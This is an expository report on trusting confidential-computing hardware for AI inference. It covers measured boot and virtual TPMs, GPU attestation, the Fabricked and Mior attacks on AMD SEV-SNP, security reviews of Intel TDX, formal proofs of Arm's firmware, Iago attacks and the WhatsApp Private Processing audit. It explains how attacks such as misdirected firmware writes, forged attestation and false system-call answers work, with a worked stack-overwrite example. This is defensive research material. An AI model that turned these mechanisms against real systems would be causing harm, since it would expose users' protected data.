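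ANSSI divides the trusted computing base (TCB) into a manufacturer's part and a "user-provided" part, and warns that the term "user-provided" can mislead. In a public cloud, the cloud provider often supplies the virtual firmware, the virtual TPM and the agents that configure or monitor the VM.

The virtual firmware matters because it runs first and starts a chain of checks. It computes a hash of the next program, the bootloader, and records it in the virtual TPM before running it. The bootloader does the same for the kernel. The TPM combines each new hash with its existing value:

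*r*<sub>new</sub> = *H*(*r*<sub>old</sub> ‖ *h*)

Here *H* is a hash function, *h* is the hash of the next program, and ‖ denotes concatenation. If the register starts at *r*<sub>0</sub> and the bootloader and kernel have hashes *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>, the final value is *H*(*H*(*r*<sub>0</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>1</sub>) ‖ *h*<sub>2</sub>). An altered kernel gives a different result and cannot undo what the TPM recorded before the kernel started.

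However, *r*<sub>0</sub>, *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> are not secret, so anyone with the genuine files can calculate the final value without running them. The value is therefore only as reliable as the TPM that reports it. ANSSI notes that some providers run the virtual TPM outside the confidential VM, alongside the hypervisor. A hostile provider could then start an altered kernel and report the value for the genuine one. ANSSI considers such a TPM untrustworthy even if its source code is public. It wants providers to keep these records in the manufacturer's hardware or in a virtual TPM inside the TEE.

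The chain can also end too early. In current clouds it usually stops once the kernel has started, before the inference server runs. The hardware's measurement does not cover the server either, because it leaves out anything the VM loads after launch.

A Kubernetes administrator can also run a command that opens a session in a confidential VM, because software inside the VM accepts instructions from the cluster's control system. If that software stays enabled, the TCB includes the control system and everyone with sufficient rights on it, even though the VM's attestation report does not describe the machines the control system runs on.

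### What is known about the GPU

NVIDIA writes the GPU's firmware, certifies its keys and publishes the reference values that customers use to check the GPU. According to Schambach and colleagues, each Hopper GPU contains a permanent identity key. At startup, the GPU creates an attestation key and signs it with the identity key. A verifier inside the VM checks with NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates, then compares the GPU's report with the reference values.

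A match between the GPU's measurements and NVIDIA's reference values shows that the GPU runs firmware NVIDIA released, but not what that firmware does, because the source is closed. The verifier also becomes part of the TCB. Intel's signature covers only the VM, so customers who don't examine the GPU's report themselves rely on software in the VM to have checked the GPU properly.

Attestation and the encryption of traffic between the processor and the GPU are fairly well documented, but much less is public about the GPU's internal firmware and registers, including the 1,042 registers that Gu and colleagues could still read from the host.

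The H100 and H200 may not encrypt their on-package memory. Schambach and colleagues write that these GPUs protect memory and registers through isolation at the PCIe connection, which links the GPU to the rest of the server. They mention encryption only for data crossing that connection. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that memory encryption arrives only with Blackwell. Both papers describe NVIDIA's design second-hand, so a customer who needs encrypted GPU memory should ask NVIDIA to confirm it for the exact model. Without encryption, a flaw in the GPU's access controls could expose weights and prompts in plaintext.

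### Fabricked and Mior

A list of trusted components can also omit something that security depends on. Researchers at ETH Zurich found two such cases in AMD's SEV-SNP.

A modern server processor consists of several chips joined by an interconnect, which carries requests to memory and devices. AMD's interconnect, Infinity Fabric, needs routing settings that specify which addresses belong to main memory and which to devices such as network cards. The device settings vary between motherboards, so AMD lets the motherboard's startup firmware fill them in. AMD does not trust this firmware, because a cloud provider can replace it.

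SEV-SNP relies on a separate security processor inside the AMD chip. At startup, this processor writes the first entries of the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory. AMD's design depended on these writes reaching main memory. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that a hostile host could prevent this.

Two weaknesses made the attack possible. AMD relied on untrusted firmware to request a lock on the routing settings, so malicious firmware could leave them unlocked. The interconnect also applied the device routes before the memory routes when the security processor accessed memory, contrary to AMD's documentation. The host could therefore divert the security processor's writes to an address where no device received them. The security processor reported success, but the table still contained whatever the hypervisor had put there.

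Schlüter and colleagues used their control of the table to turn on debugging for a confidential VM, which let the hypervisor read and change the VM's memory. They also forged attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack succeeded every time and needed neither physical access nor code inside the victim's VM.

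The team tested one AMD Zen 5 processor. They lacked suitable motherboards for Zen 3 and Zen 4, and did not try the attack on a public cloud, where providers restrict changes to firmware. They reported the attack to AMD in August 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, AMD published an advisory in April 2026 and issued firmware updates for all three generations, which suggests that the older chips were vulnerable too.

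Mior, which the same university disclosed later in 2026, exploits a separate flaw. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' web page on interconnect attacks, explains that the security processor's reads and writes go to a device the attacker controls instead of main memory. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) adds that the device was a graphics card. The team believes the security processor checks its values by reading them back, and the card could return what it had received. The check passed while part of the real table stayed uninitialized.

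The debugging attack then worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, the researchers gave a malicious VM the measurement of a harmless one, so its signed report described the wrong software. Both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding turned on, an optional feature that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory. The researchers again tested one Zen 5 processor and consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected.

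The Hacker News reports that AMD lists security firmware for Mior dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers updated platform firmware in December. Customers have to get that update through the server maker. In a cloud, the provider installs it, so a customer who distrusts the provider needs to check the firmware version in the attestation report.

| | Fabricked | Mior |
|---|---|---|
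| Assumption that failed | The security processor's writes reach main memory | Values that the security processor reads back come from main memory |
| What the attacker must control | Hypervisor and startup firmware | Hypervisor, startup firmware and a device such as a graphics card |
| Result | Access to the VM's memory, forged attestation | Access to the VM's memory, forged attestation |
| AMD's response | Advisory and firmware updates in April 2026 | Security firmware dated August 2026, platform firmware planned for December |

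Neither attack is available to every intruder. Someone who takes over a hypervisor may be unable to replace the server's startup firmware, but a hostile operator can do both. The graphics card is hardly an obstacle on an AI server.

The problem seems to go beyond two mistakes. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) found that the hypervisor could change the address settings of internal devices, such as the power management unit, and so misdirect the security processor's writes. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) describes an attack in which the security processor and the main processor cores see different contents in the same memory.

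These results do not show that Intel's design is safer, because AMD's longer list of known interconnect flaws may partly reflect its greater openness. Schlüter and colleagues could analyse AMD partly because it publishes documentation and some source code. They wanted to study Intel too, but its way of checking the interconnect's settings is proprietary and undocumented. MCHECK probably does at least part of this checking on Intel machines, and Google's reviewers could not examine it either.

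### How to tell whether the list is complete

An inventory of the trusted computing base (TCB) is complete if the guarantee holds no matter how the components outside it behave. Checking completeness therefore requires testing the excluded components. AMD's threat model clearly excluded the startup firmware from the TCB, but the security of the Reverse Map Table still depended on what that firmware did.

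A hardware manufacturer could publish every setting that affects where memory requests go, which component can change each one, and when it locks. Independent testers could then write hostile startup firmware that varies these settings, and check that the TEE either stays isolated or refuses to start. XCA doubts that anyone can test them exhaustively, because they span dozens of interdependent components. It may be more realistic to give the security processor a path to memory that untrusted software cannot redirect, which would leave far fewer combinations to test.

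The software inside the VM is easier to account for. The customer can build the image from a fixed list of files and check that it matches the attested measurement. The customer can then inspect a test VM for programs, kernel modules or remote connections that are not on the list. If the provider's agent appears there, the list was incomplete. This inspection cannot find a virtual TPM that runs beside the hypervisor, so the provider also has to disclose any service outside the VM that the startup checks rely on.

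For Intel machines, the most useful step would be to let outside reviewers read MCHECK's source code. A customer can list MCHECK in the inventory of trusted components but cannot find out which settings it checks and which it accepts without checking.

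## Security reviews and formal verification of the firmware

Intel's TDX module and Arm's Realm Management Monitor (RMM) have similar jobs. Each runs isolated from the hypervisor and carries out or rejects its requests about confidential VMs. The Linux kernel document *Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* describes the RMM as acting "a bit like a hypervisor". The RMM manages the tables that translate each VM's addresses into physical ones, while the ordinary hypervisor keeps much of the control.

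One copy of this firmware serves every confidential VM on a server, so a single error can expose all of them. If the RMM put the wrong physical address in one VM's table, that VM could read another's memory. The TDX module can map its VMs' private memory into its own address space. Swidowski and colleagues warn that an attacker who makes the module read from a chosen address could therefore reach the VMs' private data.

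Experts can look for firmware errors in a security review, or try to prove mathematically that certain errors cannot occur. Most of the public evidence about Intel's firmware comes from reviews, while the main published proofs are about Arm's firmware.

### Three reviews of Intel TDX

Google reviewed TDX 1.0 over nine months in 2022, before Intel released the chips. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) explains that the team read the source code of the module and its loaders and could question Intel's engineers. The team had no test machine and could not see the hardware design or the source of MCHECK, Intel's platform check. It examined 81 possible lines of attack and confirmed ten security issues.

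The worst flaw, which Intel scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, was in the first loader, which runs in a privileged mode that can write to the memory reserved for TDX. A processor uses a table to find the code to run when an error occurs. The loader disabled the host's table on entry and restored it just before exiting. An error between the restoration and the exit would have caused the processor to run the host's code with the loader's privileges.

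Only two of the ten issues were memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use. Most were logic errors, which Aktas and colleagues blamed on the complexity of Intel's processors. They also noted that several other Intel modules, which they did not review, run in the same privileged mode, so a flaw in any of them could compromise TDX. Intel fixed nine issues in the code and the tenth by changing its guide for firmware writers. The team concluded that TDX met "a high security bar", but acknowledged that parts of its assessment rested on trust.

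Microsoft then spent four months reviewing TDX 1.5, which added live migration. *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard et al., 2024) describes Cornelius, an emulator the team built to run the module without TDX hardware. The team examined 29 lines of attack and found six vulnerabilities, four of them in live migration.

One flaw was a circular dependency in the design. A customer decides whether to trust the migration TD, the helper VM that handles a move, by reading the attestation data of the VM being moved. But during the move, only the migration TD's keys protected that data. A hostile hypervisor could supply its own migration TD, move its own VM and rewrite that VM's measurement during the move. The processor would then put a genuine signature on a report containing the false measurement, and the customer would send secrets to the attacker's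 VM. Customers who had turned migration off were also at risk, because the attacker could rewrite that setting too.

Another vulnerability involved a processor feature that logs a program's execution to memory. The hypervisor could make logging start while the TDX module was still running and direct the log to the module's own memory. The processor would then overwrite the module, which could give the hypervisor control of it.

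Intel fixed all six vulnerabilities, partly by removing one migration option. Intel (2024) quotes Microsoft's Yair Netzer as saying, "I'm very confident, after this hackathon, with this technology." The following year Google found another serious flaw in live migration.

When a VM moves, the TDX module on the destination server starts with an empty VM and fills in its settings from an encrypted bundle. One of these settings enables debugging, which gives the hypervisor complete access to the VM. The module rejects any import with this setting turned on. Because an import can take a while, the module may pause partway through to let the hypervisor use the processor. During the pause, the module still classed the VM as uninitialised.

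In that state, the hypervisor could also call the function that creates new VMs, which does allow debugging. Even a failed call left the debug setting in place. The module then resumed the import without rechecking the settings it had already filled in, so the hypervisor could access the VM. A hostile provider could do all this on one server, after the customer had attested the VM and sent it secrets.

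Intel fixed the flaw by adding a separate state for VMs that are being imported, and the creation function cannot run in that state. Google says it never enabled live migration in production. Swidowski and colleagues advised that, until the fix was fully deployed, customers check in the attestation report that migration was off.

The other four vulnerabilities Google found leaked the module's own memory. One let a hypervisor read up to 8 kilobytes beyond the data it had supplied, including values that help protect the module from hijacking. The other three relied on a side channel created when a processor runs instructions past a safety check before the check finishes.

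| | Google, TDX 1.0 | Microsoft, TDX 1.5 | Google, TDX 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | April 2023 | August 2024 | February 2026 |
| Means of testing | None: source code and documents only | Software emulator | Real TDX server |
| Main exclusions | MCHECK, microcode, hardware design, SGX | MCHECK, SGX | MCHECK, quoting enclave, migration TD, leaks through memory access patterns |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 10 | 6 | 5 |
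| Highest severity score | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Fixes | Before the chips' release | Updates to the module and microcode | Updates from September to December 2025 |

The three teams examined different versions of the firmware with different tools, so the falling number of vulnerabilities does not show that fewer flaws remain. Each team found at least one flaw that could have defeated TDX's protection. None of the teams examined MCHECK's source code, although Google had urged Intel in 2023 to publish it.

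Fixes also take time to reach customers. Intel withheld the details of Google's latest findings until February 2026 because cloud providers need several months to test and install a new module. During that time, some customers were probably running on firmware that Intel and Google knew to be vulnerable.

### What language models contributed

Google's reviewers used the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model in the 2025 review. To find flaws in which the processor runs ahead of a check, they gave the model a description of the typical pattern and the code for one function at a time. The model processed 97 functions in about five hours and produced roughly 200 reports, almost half of them duplicates.

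After three days of sorting, the reviewers had 16 credible cases. Intel had already fixed nine, two were harmless on current processors, and five were new. Intel grouped the new cases into three vulnerabilities, so Gemini helped find three of the five vulnerabilities the review found.

Gemini was less useful for finding memory corruption and logic errors. Many of its reports looked convincing but were wrong, and checking them took the reviewers more time than anything else. It sometimes missed a safety check immediately before the line it flagged. The reviewers got better results by using a fresh session to judge each report, because a session rarely reversed its own findings.

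The module's source code came to about a million tokens, roughly the most Gemini could take in at once, so the reviewers gave it the code in pieces. The debugging flaw depended on two functions that Gemini would normally have seen separately, so it would have been hard to spot, though newer models may do better.

### How formal verification works

A review that finds no flaws may have missed them. Formal verification tries to show that no flaw of a particular kind exists. It requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what must always be true, and a model, which is a mathematical description of the program and the machine it runs on. The proof then shows that the model satisfies the specification in every possible case.

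A simple monitor might record who owns each page of memory. The host can give a page to a VM and later take it back, and a VM can write only to its own pages. The specification is that no page owned by the host contains a VM's data. When the host takes a page back, the monitor erases it before recording the host as its owner.

At the start, no page contains a VM's data, so the specification holds. Giving a page to a VM cannot violate it, because the host no longer owns that page. A VM's writes cannot violate it, because they affect only the VM's pages. Taking a page back is safe because the monitor erases it first. The specification therefore holds after any number of these operations, on any number of pages. Testing could never cover all these cases, since one tebibyte of memory has about 268 million 4-kibibyte pages.

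Suppose a programmer swaps the last two steps, so the monitor changes the owner before erasing the page. A test that inspects the page at the end will still pass, but the proof will fail because the host briefly owns a page that still contains the VM's data, and another processor core could read it during that time.

For a real program, such a proof can be very long. People usually write it with an interactive theorem prover, such as Coq or HOL4, which checks every step.

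Bounded model checking is more automatic. One of Microsoft's findings shows how it works. The TDX module used a number *n* to look up an entry in a table, but during migration it failed to check that *n* was between 0 and 3. A model checker would turn the code into a formula that has a solution only if the program can reach the lookup with *n* > 3. Without the check, *n* = 4 is a solution, and the tool reports it as an example of the bug. Adding the check leaves the formula with no solution, because it would require both *n* ≤ 3 and *n* > 3.

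The method is "bounded" because the tool follows the program for only a limited number of steps. If it follows each loop ten times, it will miss an error that first occurs on the eleventh pass.

### The proofs for Arm's firmware

Arm divides the work of isolating confidential VMs between two trusted programs. A monitor with the processor's highest privilege controls the tables that keep the hypervisor out of the VMs' memory, and the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) controls the tables that keep the VMs apart from one another. Arm (2024) describes this arrangement and says the company has verified the RMM's specification with HOL4.

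Researchers at Columbia University and Arm had already verified both programs. *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the design and its verification. VeriGu's accompanying archive of the same title contains Coq proofs that anyone can check by compiling them.

Such a proof is meant to show that the hypervisor and other VMs cannot read or change a VM's private data. Researchers often express the claim about reading by comparing two runs of the same machine that are identical except for a secret inside one VM. The hypervisor takes the same actions in both runs. If the hypervisor can never see any difference between them, it cannot learn the secret.

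Arm's engineers worked on both the specification and a prototype of the RMM. Verifying the specification can reveal a mistake in the rules, but a program may still fail to follow correct rules. The engineers therefore also used model checking on the prototype, along with tests designed to expose errors that occur when several processor cores act at once. *RealmEye* (2026) calls this the first formal verification of Arm's confidential computing firmware, but Li and colleagues published their work a year earlier.

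In *Verifying components of Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) applied another model checker to the RMM because a single tool may miss bugs. They found places where the code did not meet its specification, so even firmware that has already been through formal verification is worth checking again with a different method.

### What the proofs assume

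A proof about the RMM's code has to make assumptions about the hardware, for example that the processor applies the memory protection tables to every access and that memory requests go where Arm's documentation says they go. It must also assume that the server starts the verified program and, if the proof covers only the source code, that the compiler translates that code correctly. These proofs usually leave out side channels such as timing.

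Such an assumption failed in the Fabricked attack because AMD's interconnect did not behave as documented. A correct proof based on that documentation could still have failed to rule out the attack.

The proofs also apply only to the verified code. TF-RMM is a publicly downloadable RMM whose documentation, Trusted Firmware's *Realm Management Monitor* (2026), dates from April 2026. A proof published in 2022 cannot cover later changes unless somebody has updated it. Islet, an open-source project, has its own RMM and lists "Automated Verification" among its features. A customer would have to find out which RMM its provider runs and whether the verified version is the one in the attestation report.

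Proofs about Arm's firmware also do not apply to Intel's or AMD's, because their hardware works differently. Google's reviewers tried the proof tool Frama-C on the TDX module, but all the memory-safety warnings it produced were false alarms. Swidowski and colleagues consider the module difficult to verify formally, partly because Intel wrote it in C, which places few restrictions on how programs use memory.

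### Which flaws a proof would have caught

The flaws that researchers have found so far are a useful test of what proofs could add.

| Flaw | What a proof would have needed to catch it |
|---|---|
| The loader restored the host's error table too early | A model of what the processor does when an error interrupts the loader |
| Migration let an attacker rewrite attestation data | A specification that covered attestation and migration together |
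| The hypervisor turned on debugging during an import | A rule that imported settings cannot change, applied to paused imports too |
| The processor ran ahead of a safety check | A model of this behaviour, which most proofs leave out |
| AMD's interconnect misdirected memory writes | A model of the real chip instead of its documentation |

The debugging flaw is the strongest argument for proofs. It arose only when the hypervisor called two functions in an unusual order, which a person reading the code can easily overlook. A proof would have had to consider every possible order of calls to them.

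A proof can miss a flaw if nobody wrote a rule against it. Microsoft's reviewers noticed that the design of attestation and migration was circular, which is a mistake in the rules themselves. Reviewers can judge whether a design makes sense, and with a real machine they can discover that the hardware does not behave as documented. Formal verification and security review therefore work best together.

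### AMD's firmware and the lack of certificates

Customers also have to trust the firmware on AMD's security processor. Google reviewed it in 2022, with access to the source code and sample third-generation AMD EPYC server chips. The team found 19 issues, from misused cryptography to memory corruption, and AMD fixed them. Those chips probably already had the interconnect flaw that the Fabricked attack exploits.

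Official certificates could add independent evidence, but ANSSI found that none of these server TEEs had a Common Criteria certificate by October 2025. The scheme's highest level requires a formally verified design, so a certificate at that level would include some of the same evidence as the Arm proofs.

Certificates normally apply to one version of a product, which is awkward for firmware that changes often. Intel fixed several of the flaws Microsoft found in version 1.5.05 of the TDX module, and the latest ones Google found in versions 1.5.24 and 1.5.25. A certificate for version 1.5.05 would have covered code with serious flaws that nobody had yet reported.

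### What would show that the firmware deserves trust

The best evidence would be a formal proof about the firmware, which the manufacturer updates with every release. The manufacturer would publish the proof, its assumptions and the measurement of the finished firmware. Outsiders could then check the proof by computer, and customers could refuse to release keys to any version with a different measurement. Engineers would also need to test the assumptions on real chips, because no proof about the firmware can show that the hardware works as described.

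Simpler firmware would be easier to verify. Swidowski and colleagues want providers to be able to switch off features such as live migration for a whole server, and customers to be able to confirm this through attestation. At present, a flaw in a feature can endanger customers who do not use that feature.

They also recommend rewriting the module in Rust, a language that prevents most memory-safety errors, or letting other organisations write their own modules. Rust would have prevented some of the flaws in their report, but probably not the debugging flaw, the worst of them, because it was a mistake in logic.

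Reviews could also help estimate how many flaws remain if two teams examined the same version without seeing each other's results. Suppose one team finds six flaws and the other finds five, with three on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws, so it may have found half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about ten. Together the teams have found eight different flaws, so about two remain. If only one flaw appeared on both lists, the same reasoning would suggest a total of 30, with 20 still to find.

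This estimate is probably too low, because some flaws are hard for anyone to find. The three TDX reviews cannot provide even a rough estimate, because Intel fixed each team's findings before the next team started.

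## Malicious answers from an untrusted operating system or hypervisor

Even with flawless firmware, a program inside a TEE depends on the host. An enclave relies on the host's operating system to open files and reserve memory, and a confidential VM relies on the hypervisor for its disks, network cards and interrupts. A hostile host can return false answers that cause the program to corrupt its own memory or leak its secrets.

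*Iago Attacks* (Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) described this problem for systems that encrypt a program's memory whenever the kernel, the core of the operating system, is running. The kernel in such a system cannot read or change the program, but it still handles system calls, the requests through which programs get files, memory or the time. Programmers write ordinary software assuming that the kernel answers these requests correctly. In an Iago attack, a malicious kernel exploits that assumption by returning false answers that cause the program to harm itself.

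### How a false address takes over a program

A program keeps temporary data in an area of memory called the stack. The stack also holds return addresses, which tell the processor where to continue when a function ends. Suppose the stack occupies addresses 8,000 to 9,999, with a return address stored at 9,200.

1. The program requests 1,000 bytes of new memory to hold an incoming message.
2. An honest kernel would return the start of an unused area, such as 3,000. The malicious kernel returns 9,000, which is inside the stack.
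3. The program stores the message at addresses 9,000 to 9,999 and so overwrites the return address.
4. When the function ends, the processor continues at an address that the attacker put in the message. By chaining together fragments of the program's own code, the attacker can make it do almost anything.

The memory protection never fails in this example, because the program itself makes the harmful write.

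To prevent the attack, the program needs its own record of the memory it already uses. A new area of *n* bytes starting at *a* overlaps an existing area from *s* to *e* if *a* ≤ *e* and *a* + *n* − 1 ≥ *s*. The honest answer causes no overlap, because the new area would end at 3,999, which is below 8,000. The false answer causes an overlap, because 9,000 is below 9,999 and the new area would end above 8,000. *TrustShadow* (2017), a design for Arm processors, makes this comparison for every address the kernel returns and stops the program if it finds an overlap.

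Checkoway and Shacham used a more elaborate version to take over a program that only reserved 100 bytes. They also extracted the private key from a test server that comes with OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They ran the attacks on ordinary Linux with a modified kernel, so a particular protection system might have blocked them. But the attacks needed little more than control over the values that system calls return.

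Some false answers are harder to detect. The Apache web server used several processes that started with the same random data. To make their later random numbers differ, each process mixed in the time and its process ID, a number the kernel assigns. A malicious kernel could give two processes the same values, then replay a customer's recorded connection to the second process, so a single payment could go through twice. A range check would not help, because a kernel can legitimately reuse an ID after a process ends.

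### Missing checks in enclave software

Developers often leave these checks to a shielding runtime, a layer of software that handles all traffic between an enclave and the host. In *A Tale of Two Worlds*, Van Bulck, Oswald and colleagues (2019) reviewed the source code of eight runtimes: Intel's SGX-SDK, Microsoft's Open Enclave, Google's Asylo, Fortanix's Rust-EDP, Graphene-SGX, SGX-LKL, Keystone and Sancus. They found 35 vulnerabilities, with at least one in every runtime, and sorted them into ten classes. In the table below, a pointer is a memory address that one piece of code passes to another.

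| Missing or faulty check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Processor flags on entry | The host changes how the enclave's instructions behave |
| Stack position on entry | The enclave resumes with the wrong stack |
| Registers on exit | Secrets remain where the host can read them |
| No check on a pointer's range | The enclave reads or overwrites its own secrets for the host |
| Wrong check on a pointer's range | Some pointers into the enclave still pass |
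| Arithmetic overflow in a range check | A very large length looks small |
| Length of a text string | The search for the end of the string runs into enclave memory |
| Reading a value twice | The host changes the value after the enclave has checked it |
| Answers to the enclave's own requests | An Iago attack |
| Unused gaps in returned data | Old enclave data leaks out |

Overflow can make a check accept a buffer it should reject. Suppose a machine has addresses from 0 to 9,999 and an enclave at 6,000 to 6,999. The host supplies a buffer that starts at 5,000 with a length of 6,000. The runtime adds these numbers to check that the buffer ends before the enclave begins. The sum is 11,000, but the machine keeps only the last four digits, giving 1,000. The buffer passes the check even though it covers the whole enclave.

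Intel's SGX-SDK had a subtler flaw involving the processor flag that determines whether instructions that copy or clear a block of memory run forwards or backwards. Compilers generate code that relies on the forwards setting, but the SDK did not reset the flag when the host entered the enclave. A host that had set it to backwards could make the enclave erase the data in front of a new buffer instead of clearing the buffer. The enclave then copied the uncleared buffer to the host, possibly with old secrets in it.

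The developers confirmed the flaws, and several issued patches. Van Bulck and colleagues found the 35 flaws by reading code, so there may be more. Even Rust-EDP, which uses the memory-safe language Rust, had flaws, because Rust cannot ensure that the processor is in the expected state when the program starts.

### The same problem in a confidential VM

*Securing Access to Untrusted Services From TEEs with GateKeeper* (2022) points out that in a confidential VM, the false answers come from the hypervisor's services instead of the operating system's. Ordinary applications in the VM can therefore make system calls safely, as long as the guest kernel handles the hypervisor's answers correctly. That is difficult because ordinary kernels are written on the assumption that hardware isn't malicious, which is the reason ANSSI gave when it told customers to harden their VMs.

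| Input from the host | What the guest uses it for | What a false value could do |
|---|---|---|
| Device data | Reading disks and network traffic | Trigger a bug in a driver |
| Hardware tables | Finding and setting up devices | Make the guest run the host's instructions |
| Processor features | Choosing instructions and buffer sizes | Make the guest reserve too little memory |
| Time | Checking whether certificates have expired | Make an expired certificate look valid |
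| Interrupts | Responding to devices and errors | Run one of the guest's own routines at the wrong moment |

AMD's security processor can check the processor features that the hypervisor reports to a VM, and Intel's TDX module supplies or checks many of them. Recent AMD processors can also give a VM a clock that the hypervisor cannot speed up or slow down, but the VM still needs another source for the current date.

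Two attacks from 2024, Heckler and WeSee, showed that a malicious hypervisor can use interrupts as inputs to attack a guest, even though an interrupt contains almost no data. In Heckler, the hypervisor sent an interrupt that Linux reserved for system calls from old 32-bit programs. The guest kernel treated it as a real system call and put the result in a register that the interrupted program was using, which could turn a failed login into a successful one. WeSee used a different interrupt, one that AMD's VMs normally use to ask the hypervisor for help, to make the guest's own handler for it leak or change data.

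Linux developers responded by restricting the old 32-bit interface in confidential VMs. They also made the guest check that the stated reason for an AMD help request matches the instruction that supposedly caused it. These changes protect only customers who run an updated guest kernel.

### The review of WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp's Private Processing uses language models to summarise users' messages. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) states that the service aims to prevent anyone, including Meta and WhatsApp, from accessing those messages. The service runs in AMD SEV-SNP confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs. Meta operates the service and wrote most of its software, so the adversary includes Meta's own engineers.

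Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to review the system before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the review, on which six consultants spent a total of 12 working weeks in February 2025. They had the source code and access to working servers, and they tested the VMs with modified hypervisors and altered startup files. They did not attempt physical attacks or review the firmware from AMD and NVIDIA.

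They reported 28 issues: eight high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. The table shows the main ones that involved inputs from the host. Many of the 28 concerned other matters, such as whether Meta could single out particular users.

| Input from the host | Severity | Flaw | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup settings | High | A setting could load the attacker's code | Only listed settings, with short values and few permitted characters |
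| Hardware tables | High | Tables could contain instructions that changed guest memory | The bootloader compares the tables with an expected hash |
| GPU | High | The VM did not check the GPU's attestation report | The VM checks it before the main service starts |
| Input/output ports | Medium | The host could supply data for the guest to load into memory | The kernel allows only listed ports |
| Model and prompt files | Low | The service started even if its check of the files failed | A failed check now stops startup |
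| Names of those files | Low | The files' hash did not cover their names | None |

The startup settings came from a disk image that the host attached to each VM. One file on it set environment variables, which Linux passes to a program when it starts. One such variable loads extra code into the program, and the host could use it to run its own code with full privileges. The VM's measurement did not cover the disk image, so WhatsApp on the user's phone would still have accepted the VM as genuine.

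The hardware tables had the same weakness. These ACPI tables describe a machine's devices and can include small programs that the operating system runs while it starts. The reviewers added a table for a fake device and used it to make the guest write a chosen value to a chosen address. They demonstrated the port flaw less directly, by simulating the attack with a program inside the VM.

The GPU flaw is specific to AI services. The VM switched on the GPU's confidential mode but did not verify that it was connected to a real GPU in that mode. A Meta engineer could have attached a device that imitated such a GPU, recorded the users' data and passed the work to an ordinary GPU.

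The unfixed flaw is in how Meta hashed model and prompt files. The hash covered the files' contents, in alphabetical order of file name, but not the names themselves. Suppose one file contains the prompt for long conversations and a later file contains the prompt for short ones. A malicious engineer could rename both, keeping their order, so that the service used the short-conversation prompt for long conversations without changing the hash. Meta replied that these files cannot contain code that runs in the VM, and that its internal controls make the attack harder. This is a reasonable defence against running malicious code, but a swapped prompt could still change what the model does.

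By August 2025 Meta had completely fixed 16 of the 28 issues, including every high- and medium-severity flaw in the table, and partly fixed another four. The patched bootloader was also in the scope of a separate review by NCC Group (2025), another security company. That is useful because the fix for the hardware tables depends on the bootloader.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that these were mistakes in implementation and deployment, not fundamental flaws in TEEs, and predicts that other systems will repeat them. The hardware worked as designed in these cases. But Meta has far more security staff than most companies that rent a confidential VM, and its system still had several serious flaws shortly before launch.

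### Ways to make the guest less trusting

Encryption and authentication are the simplest defence for data that only passes through the host. According to *Ringmaster* (2026), they stop many Iago attacks that use files or network traffic, but data from the host's own devices still needs checking. For example, a cryptographic tag can show that nobody altered a network message, but not that the host's temperature sensor reported the true temperature.

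A malicious operating system can also mislead a program about files when every byte the program reads is authentic. *Securing Access to Untrusted Services From TEEs with GateKeeper* gives the example of a program that asks for a link to an existing file. The operating system creates a separate file instead, so later changes to one file will not appear in the other. The program can detect this only by tracking what state the file system should be in.

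The encryption software also has to handle its own settings safely. Trail of Bits disclosed vulnerabilities in confidential computing systems that use LUKS2, a common format for encrypted disks on Linux. An attacker with access to the storage could extract confidential data and modify the disk's contents.

Another approach is to request less from the host. *More Granular, Less Trust* (2026) describes a design for Arm CCA that gives only a program's cryptographic functions access to protected memory. It replaces the system calls those functions use for keys with secure versions. For calls that return a length, such as the size of a network message, it checks that the length fits the buffer. Checkoway and Shacham likewise thought that software would have to be written specially to run on an untrusted kernel. Doing so is practical for a small cryptographic function but much harder for a complete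 inference server.

Customers can reduce what a confidential VM requests from the host mainly by removing drivers. Hess and colleagues recommend smatch, a tool that searches the kernel's source code for places where data from the host enters. In WhatsApp's guest kernel, it flagged a driver for a type of hardware switch that the VM did not appear to need. A malicious hypervisor could have reached that code by presenting a fake switch. The customer can then give the kernel a list of permitted devices so that it rejects any others after such drivers are removed.

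Fuzzing tests the remaining code by sending it large numbers of malformed inputs and recording crashes or other unexpected behaviour. Trail of Bits fuzzed the interfaces between WhatsApp's VMs and their host. Fuzzing is good at finding memory corruption, but it can easily miss a false answer in a valid format, such as a repeated process ID.

Trail of Bits says that negative testing, which deliberately makes components misbehave, could have caught many of WhatsApp's flaws. In the failed file check, for example, the checking program correctly reported an error when the reviewers changed a file, but the main service started anyway. A test using only genuine files would not have revealed this flaw.

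Formal proof can give stronger assurance when the interface is small. *BesFS* (Shinde, 2018) presents a file-system interface with a machine-checked proof that it is safe against Iago attacks. The proof contains 118 lemmas and two main theorems in 3,676 lines. It covers only file operations, so an application would need other protection for memory, time and network requests.

### Testing whether the interface is closed

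An interface is closed if the host cannot, at any time, supply a value that makes the guest reveal a secret or run code outside its measured image. A correct measurement does not show that an interface is closed, because WhatsApp's VMs would have passed attestation while running an attacker's code.

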